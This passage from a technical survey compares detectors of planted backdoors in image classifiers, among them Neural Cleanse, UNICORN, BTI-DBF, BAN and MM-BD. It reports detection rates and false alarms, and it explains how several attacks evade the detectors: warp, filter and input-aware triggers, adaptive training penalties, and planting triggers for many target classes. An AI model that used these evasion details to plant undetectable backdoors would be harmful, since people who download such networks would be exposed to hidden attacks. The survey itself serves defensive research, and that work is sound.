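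Another test tried to confuse ARGUS with a 3×3 trigger that the attackers moved to a random place within a 16×16 area in every round of training. Without a defence, moving the trigger reduced the attack's success rate from 79% to 50%. ARGUS caught 73% of the malicious copies and held the final success rate to 1.7%.

Comparing findings with neighbouring computers filters out false triggers caused by one computer's unusual data. It may do less against natural backdoors, because two defenders who search the same network can find the same natural trigger. On FEMNIST, ARGUS wrongly rejected 27% to 40% of honest copies, depending on the trigger. Accuracy fell little, since each computer could keep learning from its own data and from the copies it accepted. Someone who has to accept or reject a single finished network couldn't make up for a wrong rejection this way.

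## Colour, transparency and triggers that are not patches

Recolouring a patch gives an attacker little protection from Neural Cleanse, because its search penalises only the size of the mask m, not the colours of the pattern p. A white 4×4 square and a 4×4 square of sixteen random colours both have a mask norm of 16.

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on square triggers in which every pixel had a random colour. They planted one in a network for each of four datasets (MNIST, GTSRB, YouTube Face and PubFig), and Neural Cleanse detected all four backdoors. Retraining the networks against the recovered triggers brought the attack success rate below 4.2%. The search doesn't have to find the right colours. When the planted squares were white, the triggers it recovered from colour images contained many pixels of other colours and still worked.

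### Detectors that have to guess the colour

Neural Cleanse adjusts the colours by gradient descent, which requires access to the network's weights. A black-box detector can only submit images and read the outputs, so it has to try colours one at a time, and there are 256³ (about 16.8 million) of them.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a detector for TrojAI's polygon triggers. They first changed one property of a planted polygon at a time. Moving the polygon made no difference to its success rate, and with a different shape the trigger still worked on 80% to 100% of images. Changing its colour or size gave success rates anywhere from 0% to 100%.

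Their detector therefore uses a plain square instead of the polygon and mainly varies its colour and size. It stamps squares of nine sizes at four positions, all in one random colour, and counts how many images confidently change class. A single random colour exposed 54% of the backdoored networks. If the results for different colours were independent, four colours would expose 1 − 0.46⁴ = 96%. The real figure is probably lower, because a network that responds to only a narrow range of colours is likely to respond to none of the four. Trying more than four colours made the detector less accurate overall, because each extra colour adds another chance of flagging a clean network.

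The detector had an AUC of 0.95 on 75 clean networks and 75 with polygon triggers. An attacker who knows the method could train the network to ignore the trigger in other colours, as TrojAI's testers did with polygons that worked only when red.

The same detector looks for colour-filter triggers by applying five Instagram-style filters in turn, and its AUC on filter backdoors was 0.93. But TrojAI's testers used the same five filters, so this result doesn't show that the detector can find other filters. On 288 test networks with both kinds of trigger, its AUC was 0.90. ABS, which needs access to the network's weights, scored 0.91.

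### Faint pictures over the whole image

Making a patch more transparent should make it easier for Neural Cleanse to find, if the backdoor still works. A 4×4 square with an opacity of 0.5 has a norm of 8, half that of an opaque one.

A faint picture laid over the whole image at an opacity of 0.2 has a mask norm of 0.2·1,024 = 205 on a 32×32-pixel image, about thirteen times that of the opaque square. The formula x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p still describes this trigger exactly, but the assumption that its mask is small no longer holds.

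Neural Cleanse still detected 59 of 60 CIFAR-10 networks that had such a blended picture as their trigger, in a comparison in *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). One possible reason is that the clean classes in those networks needed even larger masks. Another is that the search found a smaller trigger that also works. Networks trained on a faint trigger usually respond to stronger versions too, so a small piece of the picture at full opacity may be enough to activate the backdoor.

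### Triggers that no mask and pattern describe

Other triggers don't fit the formula at all. One example is a filter that turns a picture grey by replacing each pixel's three colour values with their average. It turns both (200, 100, 0) and (0, 100, 200) into (100, 100, 100). The formula multiplies the difference between two input colours by 1 − m, so it can make them equal only if m = 1. But with m = 1, every colour at that position becomes the pattern's colour, while the filter leaves a pixel of (50, 50, 50) unchanged.

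The table shows where the formula fails for each kind of trigger.

| Trigger | How it changes a pixel | What goes wrong in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | mixes in a fixed colour | nothing, but the mask is large |
| Added signal | adds a fixed amount v to the value x | x keeps its full weight, so m = 0, which also removes the pattern |
| Colour filter | computes a new colour from the old one | p would have to depend on the pixel's colour |
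| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | rounds the value to a coarser scale | p would have to depend on the pixel's colour |
| Warp (WaNet) | copies the colour from a nearby position | p would have to come from the image itself |
| Input-aware trigger | applies a pattern generated for this image | m and p both change from image to image |

WaNet warps every image slightly in the same way, but the resulting colour change depends on the image. The warp changes nothing in a stretch of plain blue sky, while at the edge of a wing it may turn a white pixel blue. BppAttack, which rounds colour values, is even harder to see. With 5 bits per colour channel, it leaves 32 brightness levels instead of 256, so rounding changes a value by at most about 4. It also uses dithering, which spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels.

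Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, measured how much these triggers hurt the older detectors. They trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for each of three triggers: a yellow patch, a warp and an Instagram filter called 1977. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the patch networks, 8 of the warp networks and 2 of the filter networks. K-Arm detected 20, 9 and 0. The problem starts when Neural Cleanse searches for the trigger. The triggers it recovered from networks with three different filters worked on 64% to 74% of new images, compared with 92% for the patch.

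### FeatureRE: looking for the trigger among the features

A warp changes different pixels in every picture, but a backdoored network has to recognise it in all of them. The same team built FeatureRE on this observation in an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022). They identified the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer's output that mattered most to the backdoor. Images with the trigger produced similar values on these neurons, whatever else was in the picture.

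FeatureRE searches for such a set of neurons as follows:

1. A small neural network F alters the clean images. It can make any kind of change, but the altered image must stay close to the original.
2. A mask selects at most 5% of the features. The altered images must all have similar values there, and FeatureRE takes their average as the trigger's signature.
3. FeatureRE copies this signature into the features of clean images and checks which class the rest of the network outputs.
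4. It flags the network if this sends more than 80% of the images to one class.

The method assumes that the trigger's features are consistent across images and independent of the features that describe the object. It no longer assumes anything about the trigger's shape, but the trigger must change the image only slightly.

The table shows how many of 20 backdoored networks each detector found in the team's own tests on CIFAR-10, which all used ResNet18. The last row gives the number of false alarms on 20 clean networks.

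| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter | 13 | 0 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| None (clean) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Xu, Liu and colleagues had less success with FeatureRE. On networks of the same architecture and dataset, it detected only 14 of 20 patches, 15 of 20 warps and 15 of 20 input-aware triggers. Its misses on patches fit the results of Lin and colleagues, whose networks with nearly opaque squares scored as clean.

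An attacker can also target FeatureRE's main assumption. Wang, Mei and colleagues added a training penalty that mixes the trigger's features with the ordinary ones, which cut FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%. An attacker might accept the accompanying drop in attack success rate from 99.98% to 93.7%, but clean accuracy also fell from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer who knows what accuracy to expect would notice.

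### UNICORN: changing the space before applying the mask

UNICORN keeps the mask and pattern but applies them to a transformed version of the image:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·p)

The function φ converts the picture into another set of numbers, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ changes nothing, the formula is the same as the original. The transformation helps with the grey filter, for example. Let φ turn the red, green and blue values of a pixel into their average and two differences, red minus green and green minus blue. The trigger can then make the pixel grey by setting both differences to zero. An ordinary mask and pattern can do this, with m = 0 for the average, and m = 1 and a pattern value of zero for the differences.

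The defender doesn't know which transformation the attacker's trigger requires, so UNICORN learns φ and φ⁻¹ as two neural networks while it searches for m and p. This makes the search much less restricted, so UNICORN adds four constraints. Applying φ and then φ⁻¹ to an image must reproduce it almost exactly. The mask may cover at most about 10% of the transformed image, so the learned transformation has to be more compact than the one in the grey example. The altered image must look similar to the original. Finally, the trigger's internal features must still produce the target class when UNICORN combines them with the other features of a different image.

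The last constraint resembles FeatureRE's assumption. On one architecture, the recovered triggers worked on an average of 94% of images with it but only 65% without it. The constraint isn't enough by itself, since adding it to Neural Cleanse raised accuracy on filter backdoors only from 52.5% to 55%.

UNICORN flags a network if a recovered trigger sends more than 90% of images to one class. In the same test as Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, it detected 19 of 20 networks with patch triggers, 20 of 20 with filter triggers and 18 of 20 with warping triggers, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

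*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls UNICORN a robust solution, citing an average success rate of 95.6% for its recovered triggers across eight attacks. But that figure comes only from backdoored networks. A search this flexible may also find a working trigger in a clean network, and the success rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

### BTI-DBF: separating the ordinary features first

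FeatureRE and UNICORN both look for the backdoor's features directly, without knowing the trigger or its target. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start with what the defender does have, which is correctly labelled clean images. Their method, BTI-DBF, first searches for a mask m over the features that minimises

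Σ L(B(a·m), y) − L(B(a·(1 − m)), y)

Here a stands for the features of a clean image, y is its correct class, and B is the part of the network that takes the features as input. The first term is small if the selected features are enough to classify the image correctly. The second term favours masks whose remaining features lead to wrong answers. BTI-DBF treats those remaining features as belonging to the backdoor.

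It then trains a generator to make small changes to images that keep the ordinary features the same and alter the others as much as possible. The suspected target is the class that the network assigns to most of the altered images. Because the method does not search each class separately, training the generator on CIFAR-10 takes about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN needs.

The paper tests whether each method identifies the right target, with 10 backdoored networks per attack and 5 runs on each. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

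| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 16% | 18% | 86% | 100% |
| Input-aware | 18% | 22% | 18% | 100% |
| Colour rounding (BppAttack) | 16% | 16% | 34% | 98% |

Tao and colleagues' search without a mask scored 16% to 22% on the last three triggers, about as badly as Neural Cleanse. Removing the mask doesn't help if the search still looks for one fixed change to the pixels.

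These tests included no clean networks, so they could not measure false alarms. Identifying the target class is also easier than deciding whether a network has a backdoor, because the method can assume that some class is the target.

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested BTI-DBF as a yes-or-no detector on 20 networks per attack. It detected all 20 with colour rounding and 19 with input-aware triggers, but only 7 with warps, 5 with patches and none with blended pictures. They trace the missed detections to the formula for the mask, which doesn't limit the mask's size. A mask that selects every feature makes the first term small and also satisfies the second, because a network that receives no features can't classify anything. On one network with a patch backdoor, the mask added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, which left almost nothing to count as the backdoor's features. When they added a penalty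 on the mask's size, BTI-DBF detected at least 18 of 20 networks for every attack.

Even when BTI-DBF identifies the target, it may not recover the trigger. *REFINE* (2025) shows an example in which BTI-DBF reconstructs a patch trigger well, but its reconstruction of a blended picture trigger looks quite different from the original. This hardly matters for detection, but a defender who uses the wrong pattern to clean incoming images may damage the object in the image and leave the trigger intact.

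### BAN: disturbing the weights instead of the image

The penalty on the mask comes from the team's own detector, BAN. It searches for small changes to the network's weights that activate the backdoor without a trigger, rather than trying to recover the trigger itself.

BAN multiplies each neuron's weights and biases by factors close to 1, chosen to cause the most errors on clean images. These errors should be spread over many classes in a clean network, but many should fall in the target class if the network is backdoored, because training has created a shortcut to that class. The effect varied a lot between runs, so BAN strengthens it by using the feature mask to remove the features needed for ordinary classification. It passes clean images through the altered network and flags the network if the predictions are concentrated in one class.

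BAN requires that small weight changes can activate the backdoor and that a clean network's errors don't favour one class. The second condition could fail for a clean network with a strong natural backdoor, since that is also a shortcut to one class. BAN is fast because it doesn't search class by class. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE.

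### MM-BD: measuring the largest margin

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, don't recover a trigger either, and their detector needs no clean images. For each class c, it starts from images of random noise and changes the pixels to make the following margin as large as possible:

g_c(x) − max g_k(x), where k is any class other than c

Here g is the score that the network gives a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. MM-BD repeats the search from 30 starting points and keeps the largest margin it finds. x can be any image, so the search makes no assumption about how the attacker alters pictures.

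The idea is that a network sees many different birds during training but the same trigger over and over. It therefore learns to respond to the trigger excessively, raising the target's score and lowering all the others. The paper illustrates this with a simple model in which each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c·x. Suppose the model classifies every training image correctly by a margin of at least τ, and the attacker adds a signal v to an image x from class s so that the model outputs the target t. Then

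(w_t − w_s)·(x + v) ≥ τ

(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives (w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ. The trigger has to overcome the original margin and then create a new one in the other direction, so its effect is at least twice the margin of an ordinary image. This explains why a trigger is so powerful, but it doesn't prove that the target has the largest margin of all classes, because an artificial image could give a clean class an even larger margin.

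To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other K − 1 classes. If H is the probability that this distribution gives a value below the largest margin, then

p = 1 − H^(K−1)

MM-BD flags a network if p is below 0.05. With 10 classes, this requires the largest margin to lie in the top 0.57% of the fitted distribution, and with 43 classes in the top 0.12%. The threshold therefore becomes stricter as the number of classes grows, whereas Neural Cleanse uses a fixed anomaly index of 2. In theory, MM-BD flags 5% of clean networks. The real rate may be somewhat higher, because leaving the largest margin out of the fit makes a clean network's margins look less spread out than they are.

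Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested patches, blended patches and added signals, and report that MM-BD also detects warps and input-aware triggers. Neural Cleanse failed on a signal added to a single pixel, even though that is the smallest area a trigger can cover.

MM-BD still depends on the attack making the target class's margin stand out strongly. In a small demonstration with three classes and 1,500 training samples, an attack with 10 poisoned samples still worked 92% of the time, but the target's margin stood out less than with 100. False alarms are likely when one class has far more training images than the rest, or when all the images in a class share a distinctive feature. In the second case the clean network in effect has a natural backdoor, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues consider ruling out such backdoors an open problem.

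### Six detectors on the same networks

Xu, Liu and colleagues ran six of these detectors, though not MM-BD, on the same CIFAR-10 networks. For each architecture (ResNet18, VGG16 and DenseNet121), they trained 20 networks with each kind of trigger and 20 clean ones. Each figure in the table is the number of networks flagged out of 60, across all three architectures. The BTI-DBF results include their correction.

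| Detector | Patch | Blend | Warp | Input-aware | Colour rounding | Clean (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| TABOR | 56 | 59 | 27 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 | 9 |
| BAN | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR found no networks with input-aware triggers and few with colour rounding. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF found most of these networks, but they missed more patch triggers and raised false alarms. A defender who replaces Neural Cleanse with FeatureRE would therefore become more vulnerable to patch triggers, the simplest attack.

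Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer methods look for features that stand out strongly, and that a patch leaves weaker ones than a warp does. To test this, they separated the features of several networks with their penalised mask and classified clean images using only the features outside it. For a patch, the network still classified the images well, with a loss of 0.26, so the mask hadn't isolated a separate set of backdoor features. For warps and input-aware triggers, the losses were 2.34 and 2.25. A network that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of log 10 = 2.30, so the features outside the mask may have contained almost no information, though Xu, Liu and colleagues take these losses as a sign of strong backdoor features. Only colour rounding, with a loss of 2.80, clearly pushed the network towards wrong answers.

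Results also depended on the architecture. UNICORN found colour rounding in 17 of 20 ResNet18 networks but only 8 of 20 DenseNet121 networks, while FeatureRE did worst on VGG16, where it found 5 of 20. Neural Cleanse found 18 of 20 patches in the 121-layer DenseNet121 with no false alarms, which makes it less likely that depth alone caused its failures on the deep networks of Qiu and colleagues.

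BAN did best overall, though its inventors ran the comparison. It had a slightly lower count than Neural Cleanse on blended pictures, 55 against 59, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also report that BAN remained effective against an attack called SSDT, whose trigger varies between images and works only on chosen source classes. Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none of the 20 networks with that backdoor.

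UNICORN raised false alarms on a third of the clean networks, far more than the 1 in 20 reported in its own paper. If 1% of downloaded networks had a backdoor and UNICORN caught 81% of them, its average in this comparison, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. BAN raised no false alarms on 60 clean networks, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. At that rate, and with 1% of networks backdoored, about six in seven of its alarms would be false.

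## Why several target classes defeat outlier tests

Neural Cleanse compares each class's mask with the masks of the other classes in the same network. If an attacker plants a separate trigger for each of many classes, the outlier test may pass the network as clean even if the search recovers every trigger. Wang and colleagues assumed that most classes would be clean, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to risk planting many backdoors in one network, but extra backdoors can lower the risk of being caught by this test.

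### Ten classes with four, five and seven targets

Suppose a network has ten classes. Each target class has its own trigger and needs a mask with a norm between 14 and 26, while the clean classes need 95 or more. The last column gives the anomaly index of the smallest norm. This index has to exceed 2 to raise an alarm.

| Norms of target classes | Norms of clean classes | Median | Scaled MAD | Index of smallest norm |
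|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 16, 18, 20 | 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 | 97.5 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
| 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 | 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 | 61 | 66.0 | 0.7 |
| 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 | 110, 115, 120 | 23 | 8.9 | 1.0 |

With four targets, the median still lies among the clean classes, and Neural Cleanse flags all four. A fifth target moves the median into the gap between the clean and target classes. Every class is then 39 to 59 away from the median, so the MAD is large and no class is flagged as an outlier.

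With seven targets, the median norm lies among those of the targets, and the clean classes become the outliers, with indices of 9.8 to 10.9. Neural Cleanse doesn't flag them because their norms are unusually large and it flags only unusually small ones. Flagging large norms too would cause false alarms whenever one class of a clean network is much harder to reach than the rest. It also wouldn't help if all ten classes were targets.

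### The measured limits

Wang and colleagues planted a trigger with a different colour pattern for each target class and increased the number of targets until Neural Cleanse could no longer detect them reliably.

| Dataset | Classes | Most targets detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB | 43 | about 8 | 19% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 37% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29% |

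All four limits are well below half, even though the median and the MAD tolerate outliers in up to half of the data. That tolerance only means that a minority of extreme values can't push the two statistics arbitrarily far. The outliers can still shift them enough to escape detection.

Each additional target moves the median towards the lower end of the clean norms. It also increases the MAD, because a smaller share of the classes lies close to the median. If there are many classes and the clean norms follow a bell curve, we can calculate how far below the clean average a target's norm must lie to get an index above 2:

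| Share of classes that are targets | Distance needed, in standard deviations of the clean norms |
|---|---|
| almost none | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 4.2 |
| 40% | 6.7 |

A norm can't be negative, so it may be impossible for a target's norm to fall far enough below the median to be flagged. If the clean norms average 100 with a standard deviation of 25, and 30% of the classes are targets, Neural Cleanse would flag a target only if its norm were below −6. It therefore couldn't flag any trigger in that network, however small.

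On YouTube Face, the index of a single target was 3.9, which by this calculation puts the limit at about 28% of classes. The measured limit was 29%, though the close match may be partly luck, since the two experiments used different triggers.

### Whether a network can hold that many backdoors

The limits of outlier tests matter less if having many target classes makes a network work badly. Wang and colleagues found that their MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks could learn a trigger for every class without losing accuracy. On YouTube Face, however, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes were targets.

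Guo, Li and Liu (2021) use this kind of capacity limit to defend their detector, AEVA. It has access only to the predicted class of each image, but it uses the same median-based outlier test, and its anomaly index drops significantly when about 30% of the classes are targets. Guo et al. argue that an attacker can target that large a share of classes only on datasets with few classes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, planting more than 14 targets while keeping the triggers effective lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

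Results in *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* make this argument look weak. The paper's attack gives each target class its own trigger, a small square of random colours that works anywhere in the image. On CIFAR-10, with 70% of the classes as targets, the triggers worked on practically every image, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. On YouTube Face, the researchers struggled to keep accuracy high with 70% of the classes as targets, so they used 30%. The triggers then worked on 97% to nearly 100% of images, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points.

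The share of classes targeted in this YouTube Face network was twice the share at which Wang and colleagues' network began to struggle. The YouTube Face network was also larger, a ResNet18 rather than an eight-layer network. The number of backdoors a network can hold therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset, and a defender can't count on that limit to stop an attacker.

### The search still finds the triggers

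On the traffic signs, inversion still worked when the outlier test failed. Wang and colleagues recovered the correct trigger for every target class, and each of these triggers had a smaller norm than the one recovered for any clean class. When they made all 43 classes targets, retraining the network against the recovered triggers cut the average attack success rate to 2.8%.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) describes a similar problem in a detector that doesn't invert triggers. Beatrix uses a network's internal features to detect poisoned images and calculates a statistic for each class. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight triggers, each targeting a different class, this statistic was much larger for the target classes than for the clean ones. But the anomaly index based on it may fail when more than half of the classes are targets.

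*Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) shows why it is difficult to replace the outlier test with a fixed threshold on the norm. Within one dataset, the norms of target and non-target classes were mostly easy to separate, but the right threshold differed between datasets. For example, 96×96-pixel images generally needed larger masks than 32×32-pixel ones, whether or not the class was a target. To choose the threshold, a defender would need networks for the same task that are known to be clean.

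Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the recovered triggers by eye. This is feasible for 43 classes, but much less so for 1,283. Inspection works best when the planted trigger is an obviously artificial square. Natural triggers can be hard to tell from a planted symbol.

### Two classes always give the same index

The outlier test fails completely on a network with only two classes, even if just one of them is a target. Qiu and colleagues proved this in a few lines. Let the two norms be t₁ and t₂, with t₁ smaller than t₂. Their median is the midpoint, (t₁ + t₂)/2, and both norms lie (t₂ − t₁)/2 away from it. The median of these two equal distances is the same number, so the MAD is also (t₂ − t₁)/2. The index of the smaller norm is therefore

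((t₂ − t₁)/2) / (1.4826 · (t₂ − t₁)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

With only two classes, the norms cancel out of the anomaly index. A network with norms of 16 and 600 has the same index as one with norms of 590 and 600, and Neural Cleanse flags neither. This rules out the method for many practical tasks, such as deciding whether a scan shows a disease.

Adding a third class makes alarms possible, but they are weak evidence of a backdoor. The median is then the middle norm, and the MAD is the smaller of the gaps between it and the other two. Neural Cleanse flags the smallest norm whenever its gap to the middle norm is more than about three times the gap between the middle and largest norms. A clean network with norms of 80, 100 and 105 is flagged with an anomaly index of 2.7, only because its two largest norms happen to be close together. If the three norms were drawn at random from a uniform distribution,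 about a quarter of clean networks would raise an alarm.

### When the target depends on the source class

In the examples so far, each trigger sends images of every class to its target. In a one-to-one or all-to-all backdoor, the predicted class also depends on the image's true class. No small trigger then sends all images to one class, so the search fails before the outlier test begins.

Stamping 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, with the trigger of an all-to-all backdoor moves each class's images to the next class, so every class loses 100 images and gains 100. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that puts more than 99% of the images into one class, but the planted trigger leaves every class with 10%, the same as with no trigger. As with a one-to-one backdoor, the search has to find some other change that moves most of the images, so the mask will usually be about as large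 as in a clean network.

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) explains that when a trigger works on every class, it largely determines the network's internal features, whatever else the image shows. When a trigger works on only some classes, the network still has to recognise the original object before it can produce an output, so images of different classes keep different features even when they carry the same trigger. The paper found that Neural Cleanse was not effective against these backdoors.

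Two target classes can be enough to defeat the outlier test. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, found that a single target's norm stood out clearly, but with two or more source-dependent targets, all classes had similar norms and Neural Cleanse classified the network as clean. Two targets among ten classes are too few to distort the median, so the failure must come from Neural Cleanse's trigger search. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, by contrast, the targets kept their small norms however many there were.

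### Searching every pair of classes

The pairwise search that Wang and colleagues proposed avoids this problem. Each search uses images of only one source class, so the planted trigger can make the classifier label nearly all of them as the target class.

Searching by source-target pairs also helps the outlier test if the network has a single trigger. The trigger can send each source class to only one target, so at most K of the K(K − 1) pairs are backdoored. In an all-to-all network with ten classes, that is 10 of 90 pairs, or 11%, so a large majority of pairs are clean even though every class is a target. But searching by pairs doesn't help against several all-to-one triggers. If seven of the ten classes are each the target of a different trigger, 63 of the 90 pairs are backdoored, which is 70%, the same as the share of classes that are targets.

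The search takes about K times as long. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer method could reduce this factor to log K, but they didn't test one. It is hard to see how it would work for a one-to-one backdoor, because the trigger only changes how the model classifies images from one source class. Searching half of the source classes together would therefore fail for the same reason as searching all of them.

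False alarms are a more serious obstacle than the running time. *UMD* tested the simple approach of inverting a trigger for every class pair and applying a median-based outlier test to the trigger sizes. The test flagged all 40 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, each with two to ten backdoored pairs, but it also flagged all 10 clean networks, although the researchers had set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

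*UMD* attributes these alarms to natural backdoors. Among 90 class pairs, a few are likely to be as similar as cats and dogs, so a small change to an image switches the classifier's prediction from one class to the other. A small trigger for one pair is therefore weak evidence of a planted backdoor, and detectors built for several targets, including UMD, also check whether the trigger works on other images or pairs.

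### How single-target detectors do on all-to-all networks

*UMD* also compared older detectors on the same networks. In its all-to-all networks, each class had its own randomly chosen target. Other networks had only two, five or eight source classes, each with a different target. Half of the networks used a patch as the trigger, and half used a faint X-shaped signal added to the image.

Each column of the table shows the share of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that each detector flagged. PT-RED searches for a small added signal for each pair of classes.

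| Detector | All-to-one | Two pairs | Five pairs | Eight pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| PT-RED | 55% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 45% |
| ABS | 90% | 40% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 30% of the all-to-all CIFAR-10 networks, but it also flagged 40% of the clean ones, so the 30% is not evidence of detection. It did poorly even on all-to-one networks, probably partly because the X-shaped signal isn't the kind of patch it is designed to find. The effect of the targets is clearer on the traffic-sign networks, where Neural Cleanse flagged 85% of the all-to-one networks, 35% of the all-to-all ones and 10% of the clean ones.

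ABS lost the most on CIFAR-10. It looks for neurons that push images of all classes towards one target, and an all-to-all backdoor doesn't need such neurons. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it still detected 70% of the all-to-all networks, compared with 100% of the all-to-one networks. The 70% covers only networks with the X-shaped signal, because the patch attacks mostly failed in that all-to-all setting.

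K-Arm performed best, presumably because its search includes one-to-one triggers. It detected 75% of the all-to-all networks on traffic signs and 80% on Imagenette. These figures somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice, because the researchers used networks they already knew to be clean or backdoored to set the thresholds for K-Arm and ABS, fixing the overall false positive rate at 5%. A defender with a single unknown network couldn't set the thresholds this way.

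It isn't clear why K-Arm found fewer CIFAR-10 backdoors as the number of pairs grew, since each pair should be a separate opportunity to find the trigger. Weaker attacks may be part of the reason. *UMD* notes that a trigger with many source-dependent targets usually works on fewer than 100% of the images in each pair, and its networks had attack success rates as low as 78%. A search that requires a trigger to flip 99% of the images will reject a planted trigger that flips 80% and look for a larger one. *UMD* therefore recommends against setting the required flip rate too high.

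Newer detectors may not cover these configurations either. *DeBackdoor* (2025), which searches for triggers using only a network's outputs, supports all-to-one and one-to-one backdoors. It outperformed older detectors in most of its tests, but those tests used the target configurations it was built for.

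## Detectors built for several target classes

Outlier tests fail on networks with many target classes because they compare each class with the others. Several later detectors test each class, or each pair of source and target classes, separately. They invert a trigger on some images and measure its transferability, which is how often it also works on other images.

In a clean network, a small change that pushes one image into another class has little effect on how the network classifies most other images. A planted trigger works on many images because the attacker trained the network to respond to it. A change that transfers to many images is therefore evidence of a backdoor, no matter how many other classes are targets. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the triggers of natural backdoors, which arise without an attacker, also transfer.

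Neural Cleanse's 99% rule ensures that every trigger it returns works on most images, even in a clean network. A detector can therefore use transferability as evidence only if it inverts the trigger on one group of images, or on a single image, and tests it on others.

### A threshold of one half

Xiang and colleagues developed a test of this kind for networks with two classes, where Neural Cleanse always gives the same anomaly index. The test takes two random images, X and Y, from the same class. It finds a nearly minimal change that makes the network misclassify X, and applies that change to Y. The expected transferability (ET) is the probability that the network also misclassifies Y.

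The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let b be the probability that the changes transfer in both directions, from X to Y and from Y to X, and let n be the probability that they transfer in neither. In the remaining cases they transfer in one direction only. Both images come from the same distribution, so the two directions are equally likely, and

ET = b + (1 − b − n)/2 = 1/2 + (b − n)/2

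ET is above 1/2 exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither. If b = 0.9 and n = 0.02, as one might expect with a backdoor, ET is 0.94. If b = 0.1 and n = 0.7, it is 0.20.

The formula contains neither the image size nor the trigger size, so the same threshold can work for different datasets. Xiang and colleagues report that it worked across datasets, attacks and inversion methods, using 20 clean images per class. However, the formula doesn't guarantee that every clean network stays below 1/2, because a network could exceed it if the same small change moved most of its images into the other class.

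For networks with more classes, the researchers tested each class as a possible target, using images from the other classes. They planted one to three backdoors per network and used only one to three clean images per class.

The trigger still has to work on most of these images. Suppose it works on a share q of them, and each of the rest needs its own change that doesn't work on other images. A trigger recovered from one image then works on another with probability q², which exceeds 1/2 only if q is above 0.71. In a ten-class network, a backdoor that works on seven of the nine possible source classes would have an ET of 0.60. With six source classes, the ET would be 0.44, and the test would miss the backdoor.

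### MTD: one search per image

*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, by a team that includes several of the inventors of STS, tests the attack described earlier, with a movable square for each target class. According to a later version, *Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks*, the targets were 7 of 10 classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 30 of 43 on the traffic signs and 384 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The 384 targets on YouTube Face are just above the 375 that Neural Cleanse could still handle in Wang and colleagues' tests.

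This attack also resists some repairs. On one CIFAR-10 network, removing neurons, starting with the least active, didn't weaken the backdoor until almost none were left. The repair method NAD reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 55%, but the repaired network classified only 48% of the stamped images correctly.

The team's detector, MTD (Multi-Target Defense), works as follows:

1. It takes one clean image, blanks out everything except a small region, and changes the pixels in that region until the network outputs a chosen class.
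2. It treats the change as a candidate trigger and pastes it onto a separate set of clean images.
3. It calculates the entropy of the predicted classes, which is low if most images go to the same class.
4. It flags the chosen class if the entropy for any of its candidates is below a threshold, and flags the network if it flags any class.

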